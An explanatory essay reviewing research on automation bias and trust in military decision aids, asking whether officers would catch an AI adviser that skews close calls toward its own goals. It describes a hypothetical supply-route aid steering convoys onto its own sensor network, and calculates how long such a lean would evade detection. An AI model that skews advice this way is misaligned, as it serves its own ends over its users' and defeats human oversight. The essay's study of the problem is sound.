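# Does research on trust in military decision aids predict whether officers would notice subtly misaligned AI advice?

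## What is automation bias, and what is subtly misaligned advice?

A decision aid is software that gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces use decision aids to identify aircraft, rank targets and plan the movement of troops and supplies. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied what people do when such an aid is wrong, at first mostly with pilots and later also with doctors and military personnel. In these experiments, the aid is typically right most of the time, but the researchers plant some wrong answers and count how many each participant catches.

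Unlike those planted answers, an AI adviser's bad advice could serve a goal. AI safety researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues goals that its users do not share. A misaligned adviser could give sound advice nearly always and favour its own goals only when the choice is close. Experiments on random mistakes may or may not predict whether an officer would notice this.

### Automation bias and complacency

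Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's output, or its silence, instead of weighing other available evidence. The classic demonstration is a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026). One engine was on fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the other. Three quarters of them did, although the cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

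Shutting down the wrong engine is a commission error, in which the person acts on a wrong cue. In an omission error, the aid gives no alert and the person does nothing, although other evidence calls for action. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* mentions the case of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground.

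Automation bias is closely related to complacency, in which people detect fewer malfunctions in an automated task than they would if they did the task by hand. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both phenomena in 2010 and explained them largely by attention. An operator with too many things to watch will see little use in checking an aid with a good record, and will attend to something else. Because the aid is usually right, skipping the checks usually does no harm, and the operator learns to see it as safe. When the aid eventually makes an error, the operator either has not looked at the contradicting evidence or has looked without taking it in.

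If this account is right, the bias should vary with the aid and the task, and it does. It tends to be stronger when the aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. Workload, time pressure and how an organisation assigns responsibility also affect it. But competition for attention can't fully explain the bias, because a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found it in people who had only one task, such as reading a scan.

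Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias by whether the person consulted the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person never consults it. Their example is a study of 120 final-year medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed it. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the aid anyway. Their example is an experiment in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 cases, the pathologists dropped their own estimate for the AI's, which helped in 29 cases and hurt in 38.

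The pathologists may have behaved sensibly, because the experiment did not control for their confidence, and someone unsure of an estimate has reason to defer to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues answer this objection with the example of a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on too few applicants with irregular incomes, but still defers to it when assessing such an applicant. Low confidence doesn't excuse the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the system in that case. The example seems to show that automation bias can differ from sensible deference, though it does less to show that the pathologists were biased. It matters for misaligned advice because a military officer might also know that an aid has a weakness and still follow it in a case where the weakness applies.

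Both kinds of automation bias require that contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues count information as available if someone with the right expertise could, with enough mental effort, recognise that it contradicts the advice. They exclude evidence that workload or design makes practically inaccessible. Reports on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to draw up lists of potential targets in Gaza, describe analysts who approved names within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if those analysts had no time to check, the resulting errors were wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. A great deal of skewed advice would not meet the condition that contrary evidence was available.

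### Trust and algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject an aid's advice even when following it would improve their decisions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named it, give the example of a commuter who leaves the usual road to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would still trust their own judgement after this mistake, but many would stop trusting a navigation app that made it.

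This reaction probably doesn't protect people from a subtly misaligned adviser, because an adviser that errs only in close calls makes no blatant errors. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments in which blatant errors put people off an algorithm more than errors that were equally wrong but harder to spot.

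Researchers call the match between how much a person relies on an aid and how reliable the aid is trust calibration. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. They also define resolution, which is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An officer with poor resolution trusts a superb aid and a mediocre one about equally.

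They define trust in terms of goals, and the older literature they survey distinguishes expecting the other party to perform its role competently from expecting it to put the trusting person's interests before its own. Automation research has mostly measured the first expectation, which was reasonable when automation meant autopilots and checklists. A misaligned adviser could pass every test of competence and still fail to put the user's interests first.

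Recent work has moved from asking people how much they trust an aid to recording what they do with its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such experiments. It adopts a definition in which reliance is appropriate when a person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their results may not apply to officers. A more basic reason for care is that the definition only works if each piece of advice is either correct or incorrect.

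### Skewed advice

A hypothetical planning aid compares two roads for supply convoys each day and recommends one. If a bridge is down or one road is two hours longer, it recommends the better road. Often, though, the difference in travel time or risk is smaller than the uncertainty of the estimate. In those cases the aid tends to recommend the road that depends on its own network of sensors and relay stations. No single convoy suffers much. Over some months, however, traffic, fuel and repair crews concentrate along the networked roads, the other roads are neglected, and the brigade finds it harder to do without the aid, although its commander never chose that.

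Subtly misaligned advice is mostly sound but consistently skewed towards an end the user does not share. Ordinary errors, by contrast, serve no aim and, in most experiments, occur independently of one another.

A skew could arise in several ways. The developers might have rewarded the aid in training for deliveries that its network confirmed, so that it learned to favor roads where confirmation is easy. Training might also have given it something closer to a goal of its own, such as keeping the network in use. The data could cause a skew without the aid having any goal, for instance if past records cover the networked roads well and the others poorly, and the aid gives lower ratings to roads it has little data on. Or an enemy who wants convoys on predictable roads, or a supplier who wants to sell more relay stations, might have tampered with the model or its data. Strictly, only a goal acquired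 in training makes the aid misaligned in the sense that worries AI safety researchers, but all of these skews could look the same to the officer reading the recommendations.

Five features help classify any kind of bad advice: how often it occurs, whether it has a direction (the errors push the same way), whether the errors are independent or one makes the next more likely, whether the user can check a single case, and whether anyone can identify the cause. Direction and independence are easy to confuse, but errors can be linked without having a lasting direction. For example, a jammed sensor may produce a week of linked errors that push one way and, after the next jam, a week that push the other way.

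| Feature | Typical planted error in an experiment | *Royal Majesty* | Supply-route aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | At a rate the researcher sets | Continuous once the fault began | Only when the routes are nearly equal |
| Direction | None | Away from the planned course | Towards its own network |
| Independence | Yes | No, one fault behind all of it | No, one preference behind all of it |
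| Checking one case | Possible by design | Possible against other signs of position | Hardly possible, as both routes are defensible |
| Cause | The researcher's plan | Equipment fault | Open: training, data, tampering or chance |

The cruise ship in the table shows that an ordinary fault can also push steadily in one direction, so a consistent direction doesn't prove purpose. The supply-route aid is different because its advice leans in one direction and nobody can check the cases one by one. There is also little ground-truth feedback, meaning information, received after a decision, about what the right answer was, because when the convoy arrives, nobody learns how it would have fared on the other road.

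"Noticing" bad advice can therefore mean three things. Case-level detection is noticing that one particular recommendation is wrong, for example that a convoy should have taken the southern road. Pattern-level detection is noticing that many recommendations, each defensible alone, lean the same way. Attribution is deciding whether a bad recommendation or result came from chance, bad data, an enemy, a fault or the aid's own aim. An officer can succeed at one of these and fail at another. A staff officer with six months of logs might see the lean without being able to fault any single recommendation. Another might catch one plainly bad recommendation but wrongly blame an old map.

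The definition of automation bias applies only to individual decisions. An officer who accepts the networked road when the options are nearly tied ignores no contrary evidence, because that day's file contains none. The evidence is in the accumulated record of past decisions, and whether it counts as within reach depends on whether anyone keeps that record and has time to read it.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, point out that people cannot detect unfair outputs until they have chosen a standard of fairness. Similarly, they cannot detect a skew in the record until they know what the record should look like. An even split between equal roads is one possible standard, but sensors have real value to a convoy, and a commander might want the networked road to be chosen in most ties. A lean toward that road is a skew only if it departs from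 what the commander wants, and commanders seldom write down how they would break ties.

### Measuring whether people notice

Suppose an officer accepts or objects to each recommendation. An objection is a hit if the recommendation is bad and a false alarm if it is good. The hit rate alone is a poor measure of how well an officer can tell bad recommendations from good ones, because an officer who objects to everything scores 100%.

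Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study hearing and vision, combines the two rates. It assumes that every recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion. Bad ones arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the officer objects whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Two quantities then describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells bad advice from good. Criterion, written c, is how much suspicion the person needs before objecting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

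d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of advice apart. A positive c means the person is reluctant to object, and a negative c means they are ready to.

A hypothetical officer objects to 25% of bad recommendations and 5% of good ones. The z values are −0.67 and −1.64, so d′ is 0.97 and c is 1.16. After a briefing on the dangers of AI advice, the officer objects to 40% of bad recommendations and 10% of good ones. The z values are now −0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is 1.03 and c is 0.77. The officer objects more often but is hardly better at telling bad recommendations from good ones, so the hit rate alone would make the briefing look more successful than it was. If the briefing had raised hits to 40% and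 left false alarms at 5%, d′ would have risen to 1.39.

When bad advice is rare, the briefing can add many more wrong objections than catches. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recommendations are bad. Before the briefing, the officer catches 10 of them and wrongly objects to 48 sound ones. Afterwards, the officer catches 16 and wrongly objects to 96. With 48 more wrong objections for only six more catches, staff at a busy headquarters may soon stop listening to the officer.

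A change in criterion can still be useful. If one missed error could lose a convoy, the extra objections may be worthwhile. But problems with sensitivity and criterion need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, and the remedies for that would fail if they had instead become worse at seeing faults.

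The formulas are based on the assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad advice. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal widths particularly doubtful. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the criterion, so the difference between 0.97 and 1.03 should not be treated as meaningful.

Studies also differ in what they count as a hit or a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) counts correcting an AI error as a hit and changing a true statement as a false alarm, which matches the usage above. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Under that scheme, the officer's rates before the briefing are 95% hits and 75% false alarms, so d′ is still 0.97 but c becomes −1.16. Sensitivity can be compared directly across the two schemes,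 but the criterion changes sign.

In pattern-level detection, officers judge the aid as a whole, so a single trial is a whole run of recommendations. A hit is a report of a lean in an aid that has one, and a false alarm is a report of a lean in an aid that has none. An officer who works with one aid for a month supplies only one answer, which is too few to calculate a rate. A researcher would have to pool answers across officers, which Stanislaw and Todorov advise only for people of similar sensitivity and similar willingness to object. The study would also need a group whose aid has no lean, because otherwise the researcher could not tell officers who had spotted a lean from officers who distrust every computer.

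## How well do military personnel catch a decision aid's ordinary errors?

In a 2025 experiment, West Point cadets who received wrong advice from an AI switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time. Students in an older series of experiments for NASA followed an automated aid's wrong instructions about 65% of the time. In other experiments, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI than when it came from human analysts. Cadets may well be more careful than students, but much of the difference between these results probably comes from how the researchers set up the tasks.

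### Planting errors in a reliable aid

The method of planting a few errors in an otherwise reliable aid comes largely from work that psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier did for NASA in the 1990s. Skitka's final report on the project, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching a map and a set of gauges. They had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

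Each student went through 100 events, and the aid handled 88 of them correctly. It stayed silent on six events that required the student to act, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so students could catch an error just by glancing at another part of the screen.

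Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, so general inattention can't explain the errors. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the aid was worth having, as the average number of correct responses shows:

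| Events | What the aid did | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Gave the right prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 | Stayed silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 | Gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | About 6 |
| 100 | All events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, users got about eleven responses right that they would otherwise have got wrong, and about six wrong that they would otherwise have got right, a net gain of five. If their behaviour had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful only once about a fifth of its output was wrong. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which a military user would not do, because a single wrong instruction could do more harm than a dozen missed waypoints. But it helps explain why people keep relying on an aid they know to be imperfect.

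The students knew the aid made mistakes. They estimated that it was about 81% reliable, both at announcing events and at giving correct instructions, when the actual figure was 94% for each. On average, they followed it too readily even though they underrated it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, so the errors may have depended on whose job they thought the checking was.

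Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they had to. A third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Working in pairs, seeing the reminder and being ordered to verify made no difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors but had no effect on omission errors. Students with that training made 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 after the normal training and 3.31 under the order to verify.

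One plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people something to check, if they remember to be suspicious. When the aid is silent, nothing prompts them to check, so only constant monitoring would help. Skitka does not report how many correct instructions each group rejected, so it is unclear whether the trained students became better at recognising wrong instructions (higher sensitivity) or only more suspicious of all instructions (a lower criterion).

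All of these participants were students with a few minutes of practice. But Skitka mentions a companion experiment at NASA in which automation bias persisted even among professional pilots flying in two-person crews.

### Friend or foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied the question with a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

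In each of the ten rounds, the participant gave a first answer and then usually received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The participant could then keep or change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the team member as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. In about one round in nine, the participant received no recommendation and the first answer stood.

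Horowitz and Kahn also randomised whether the recommendation was right. Four of the eight kinds of advice were right and four were wrong, so the aid was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two answers. The participants had little chance of finding this out, because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it would have disagreed with about half of their first answers, however skilled they were, so they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Those who had done better in practice switched less often. After AI advice, participants who had got every practice round right switched 18% of the time, and those who had got none right switched more than 25% of the time.

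Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background, an index of how much a person knows about AI, has heard about it and has used it. Their main finding is that people with a moderate background were the most likely to switch after AI advice. They had a 25% chance of switching, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some exposure rely on it too much, and people with a lot of exposure know when to check it.

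The curve is weaker evidence about catching errors than it looks, because switching to a right answer counts the same as switching to a wrong one. It mostly shows how readily people defer to the AI, which is closer to the criterion than to sensitivity. A supplementary analysis of participants with low practice scores comes closer to measuring sensitivity. It looks at whether they switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and kept their answer when the reverse was true. Their accuracy rose from around 50% among those with little AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. If this result holds up, people who know more about AI may be better at telling its good advice from its bad, as well as less inclined to accept it.

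### West Point cadets

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz later repeated the experiment at the US Military Academy with Laura Resnick Samotin. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were no older than 25 and had been to university. It measures automation bias using only AI advice and only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

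Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, counting all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. A regression restricted to rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The estimate for cadets is fairly uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) because it is based on only 20 errors.

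Even these percentages are hard to interpret, because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants counted as following advice if they switched to it, so those who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer had nothing to switch. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But the cadets' results cover 516 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four ninths of those rounds would have had AI advice, or about 524. Only half of those should have involved a contradiction.

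If the agreements were left in, the study understates how often people abandoned a right answer when wrong advice contradicted it. Cadets would have done so in roughly 10% of those cases and the public in roughly 35% if first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as answers in practice, where cadets scored 77% and the public 52%. These figures are rough because the timed rounds were harder than practice, but the cadets' advantage would be larger than the published one.

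The finding on algorithm aversion is more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of all rounds and the public in 45.1%. Since only about half of the advice was correct, both groups would have to have rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice they received. That is hard to believe of people who mostly described AI as exciting and useful. It is much more likely that the count includes participants who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. But they also conclude that aversion was significantly more common than automation bias in both groups, and the counts don't seem to support this.

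It is unclear how much of the cadets' advantage comes from being cadets. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets in May 2025. The cadets were recruited from a compulsory course, where 45% of those invited volunteered, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The difference in skill may matter most. A practice score of 52% on a choice between two answers is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. A gap remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

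Kahn and colleagues suspect that training explains the result. All West Point cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them to work with AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". But the study had no group of untrained cadets, and Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot prove the link. One result also counts somewhat against it: AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression controlled for the other factors, so knowledge of AI may not be what protects the cadets. Skitka's experiment is better evidence that training works because she varied the training herself, though her participants were students and the lesson was much simpler.

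Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good trust calibration, and in general an officer should trust a tested system more. In this experiment, however, the tested adviser was wrong just as often as the untested one. So cadets listen to assurances about testing, which helps them only if the assurances are accurate.

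The experiment also measured only commission errors. Participants never had to notice something the AI had left out, and Skitka's training did not reduce omission errors of that kind.

### A replica of a targeting system

The largest of these studies with military participants is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI system that a military uses for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially in scenarios with high collateral damage.

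In a study described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants approved strikes more readily if human analysts had supplied the intelligence than if an AI had. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

At least in this setting, people did not simply approve whatever a targeting system recommended, contrary to what legal and ethical writing about military AI often assumes. But approving fewer strikes doesn't show that they caught the system's errors. If officers review 100 recommendations from an AI, ten of them wrong, and approve 50, they might have approved all ten of the wrong ones or none. If they approve 60 of 100 recommendations from human analysts, the comparison shows that they are more cautious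 about the AI, but not how many wrong recommendations they approved.

The comparison also does not rule out over-reliance. Officers could defer too much to both human analysts and the AI, yet look averse to the AI because they deferred to it slightly less. Preferring the human analysts might be sensible, since an officer may have years of experience with them and be able to question them, but have no experience with the system in the experiment. Showing that this preference is aversion in the strict sense would require knowing that the AI's information was at least as good as the analysts'.

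The effect of the more detailed information is similarly ambiguous. The abstract describes this information as a form of explainable AI, meaning features that show users what a recommendation is based on, and reports that it led to more thoughtful evaluation. It clearly made people more accepting of the AI. That is an improvement if the details helped them confirm sound recommendations, but if people simply find a recommendation more convincing when it comes with supporting details, they would also become more accepting of wrong ones. A difference in approval rates can't show which of these happened.

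Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre also concluded that people may not always consider an AI aid's data, although most researchers assume they do. They recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, rather than surveying them.

### Why some studies find bias and others aversion

Real accidents have also been blamed on both too little and too much reliance on automation. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to failures in the automated system for tracking and identifying aircraft, and partly to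 an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

The experiments disagree partly because they compare different things. Skitka compared what people did with what the gauges showed, and the easier rounds of the aircraft task also had right answers to compare people's choices with. The Israeli study compared an AI with human analysts. The same officer could follow a lot of wrong advice from an AI, as in the first kind of study, and still prefer human advice when given the choice, as in the Israeli study.

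It also matters whether people form a judgment before they see the advice. In the aircraft task, participants had to look at the evidence and commit to an answer before the advice arrived, so they had a view of their own to defend. The NASA students were busy with the joystick when the aid displayed what to press, and many probably never looked at the gauge. The experiments found far more automation bias in the NASA task, as one would expect if attention explains most of it. A military procedure in which the officer sees the recommendation first is closer to the NASA task.

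Reliability probably has a similar effect. Lyell and Coiera's review, as cited by Kahn and colleagues, also found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The NASA students could learn from dozens of correct prompts that checking seldom found an error. The cadets each received AI advice in only four or five rounds, about half of it wrong, and had no time to form a habit of not checking. Their low error rate may not last through months of work with a reliable system.

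The tasks also differ in their stakes and default choices. Pressing a button for a simulated gauge has no real consequences, whereas approving a strike means taking responsibility for deaths. Kahn and colleagues mention research showing that people blame harmful actions more than harmful failures to act. An officer who doubts a recommended strike can avoid blame by refusing it, which would look like aversion to the AI. When the safe default is to follow the aid, such as by evacuating a position it reports to be under threat, the same wish to avoid blame could look like automation bias.

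Workload could explain why the Israeli results differ from reports that analysts approved Lavender's targets within seconds. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. People who carefully weigh a handful of strikes in an experiment might not do so at that pace. However, Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of approval within seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' rules could have led to errors without any individual analyst showing automation bias. None of these experiments would detect that, because they test people alone or in pairs, outside any chain of command.

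### What kind of errors the experiments used

On the five features of bad advice, the planted errors look like this:

| Feature | NASA flight task | Aircraft task (public and cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 12 of 100 events | About half of all recommendations |
| Direction | None, with six silences and six wrong instructions | None, as correctness was random |
| Independence | No link between errors, which the researchers spread across the flights | Yes |
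| Checking one case | Easy, by looking at the gauges or the map | Possible in the easier rounds, but not always in the harder ones |
| Cause | The researchers' plan | The researchers' random assignment |

The Israeli study doesn't fit in the table because it varied the source of the information and the amount of detail, and its published findings are about approval, not detection of planted errors.

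None of these studies tested an aid whose errors consistently leaned in one direction. In the aircraft task, such an aid might have repeatedly called doubtful aircraft hostile, but Horowitz and Kahn used random assignment to prevent any consistent pattern. Each participant also saw only about two wrong recommendations from an AI, too few to form a pattern. The main results combined both kinds of mistake, counting a friendly aircraft called an enemy the same as an enemy called friendly. The NASA students each saw twelve errors, enough to notice a crude pattern, but Skitka spread them evenly across the three types of event. The researchers asked the students how often the aid had failed, but not whether its failures had anything in common.

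## Why is a consistent lean harder to see than random error?

A single recommendation to use a washed-out road shows an officer that an aid makes mistakes. An aid that favours its own networked road only when the choice is close may never make a recommendation that looks wrong. Its lean shows up in a count of its choices over many days, and fairly simple statistics show how long that count has to be.

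### One obvious error or many defensible choices

Suppose a supply-route aid makes an obvious error in 10% of cases, independently each time. An officer who sees 15 cases has a 79% chance of meeting at least one error (1 − 0.9^15). Even an officer who catches only half of the errors has a 54% chance of catching at least one in those 15 cases.

Now suppose the aid makes no obvious errors, but when the two roads are nearly equal, it picks road A, the networked one, 60% of the time, while a sound aid would pick it 50% of the time. The lean changes about one choice in ten, the same share as before. In 15 near ties, the officer will see about nine A's instead of seven or eight, but a sound aid would produce nine or more 30% of the time. The officer also can't tell which A's the lean produced, because a sound aid might have made any one of those choices.

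People seem to have a similar difficulty even with all the figures in front of them. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, a study in *Psychological Science*, gave participants the qualifications and salaries of women and men in ten departments of an invented company. The company underpaid one sex relative to its qualifications. Participants easily detected the underpayment when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department, but had more trouble when no department showed such a reversal. Like the washed-out road, a reversal can be noticed from a single case, in this study one department.

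### How many cases it takes

An officer who wants to test for the lean has to choose which error rates to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of wrongly judging a sound aid to be skewed and an 80% chance of detecting a skewed one. Statisticians call the second figure the power of the test. The test here is one-sided because the officer is looking only for a lean towards road A.

In n near ties, a sound aid picks road A 0.5n times on average, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.5 × 0.5), which is 0.5√n. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average. The officer should therefore object when the number of A's exceeds

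0.5n + 1.645 × 0.5√n

The skewed aid picks road A 0.6n times on average, with a standard deviation of √(n × 0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49√n. For 80% of its results to exceed the officer's threshold, the threshold must lie 0.842 standard deviations below that average, at

0.6n − 0.842 × 0.49√n

Setting the two expressions equal gives 0.1n = 1.235√n, so √n is 12.35 and n is about 153. The exact figure is about five higher, because the number of A's has to be a whole number.

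The number of cases needed to detect a lean is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a lean half as large takes about four times as many cases. The table also shows how long the count would take if the roads were nearly equal on one day in three.

| How often the aid picks road A in near ties | Near ties needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 153 | 15 months |
| 55% | 617 | 5 years |
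| 52% | 3,862 | 32 years |

Few officers stay in one post for five years. A lean of 52% would outlast their careers, and probably the aid.

### Dividing the cases among officers

At a real headquarters, several officers would probably split even the 153 cases among themselves. Suppose one of them sees 15 near ties and objects if the aid produces at least 12 A's. A sound aid would produce that many only 1.8% of the time. The officer can't lower the threshold much, because a threshold of 11 would raise the false alarm rate to 5.9%. At 12, the officer would detect the 60% lean about 9% of the time.

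In signal detection theory, an observer's sensitivity (d′) to a 60% lean is roughly 0.2√n, where n is the number of cases seen. That is about 0.77 for this officer, who sees 15 cases, and about 2.5 for someone who sees all 153. The officer's figure already assumes that the officer counts perfectly, so training or greater suspicion can't raise it. Someone who relies on memory and a general impression would presumably do worse.

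Suppose ten officers see 15 near ties each, 150 in all. If the headquarters investigates whenever any officer objects, it catches the skewed aid 61% of the time but also investigates a sound aid 16% of the time. If it waits for two objections, false alarms fall to about 1%, but detection falls to 23%. A clerk who added up the ten tallies and objected at 86 or more A's would catch the lean about 77% of the time, with false alarms of about 4%. The clerk has the same evidence as the officers, but each officer reduces 15 observations to a yes or a no before anyone combines them. An officer who saw 11 A's says nothing, so the headquarters never learns of that count.

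### Why a small lean can still matter

A lean that takes months to detect could still be large enough to matter, depending partly on how its effects add up.

Suppose the aid also recommends how much fuel to send along road A, and each recommendation has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one truckload. Some recommendations are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel, and their total after n recommendations has a standard deviation of √n truckloads. A lean of 0.1 truckloads per recommendation doesn't cancel, so it adds up to 0.1n truckloads.

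| Recommendations | Typical total of random errors | Total of the lean |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9 truckloads | 1.5 truckloads |
| 100 | 10 truckloads | 10 truckloads |
| 400 | 20 truckloads | 40 truckloads |

The lean in any single recommendation is a tenth of the typical random error. Over 100 recommendations, the total lean equals the typical total random error, and over 400 it is twice as large.

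The effect of the lean builds up before anyone could reliably detect it. Officers seldom learn the size of each error, but even if they knew it exactly, a one-sided 5% test would find this lean only 26% of the time after 100 recommendations and 64% of the time after 400. Reaching 80% would take about 620 recommendations, by which time the lean would have moved about 62 truckloads.

The comparison understates the harm from random errors, however, because it assumes that they can cancel. Extra fuel on Monday can make up for too little on Tuesday, but a lost convoy cannot be recovered. If each obvious error loses a convoy, a 10% error rate loses an average of 0.1 convoys per case, and the total loss also grows in proportion to n. A small lean in near ties would usually do much less damage. It is most dangerous when its cumulative effect matters, for example when a brigade ends up depending on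 one road or supplier.

### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 153 cases assumes that the officer knows how often a sound aid would pick each road. Suppose that a sound aid would pick road A in 55% of near ties because of its sensors. If an officer tests that aid against a rate of 50%, the chance of wrongly finding it skewed rises from about three in ten with 153 cases to more than nine in ten with 1,000. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the commander would rather use road B in most near ties, to keep the enemy guessing, then an aid that splits its choices evenly is skewed towards road A but looks fair.

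*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in recognising discrimination. Someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how the official treats everyone else. To study how well people spot biased decisions about pay rises, the researchers first taught participants a rule for who deserved one. Officers usually have no such rule for choosing between nearly equal options.

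The officer could instead estimate the sound rate from a second aid that they trust. But chance affects both aids' tallies, which roughly doubles the number of cases needed from each. For a 60% lean, the officer needs about 305 near ties per aid, or 610 in total. The comparison also shows only that the aids differ, not that either is sound. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The lower average doesn't make Gemini-2.5 a sound standard, since it chose civilian targets too. If both aids share the same lean, the comparison won't reveal it.

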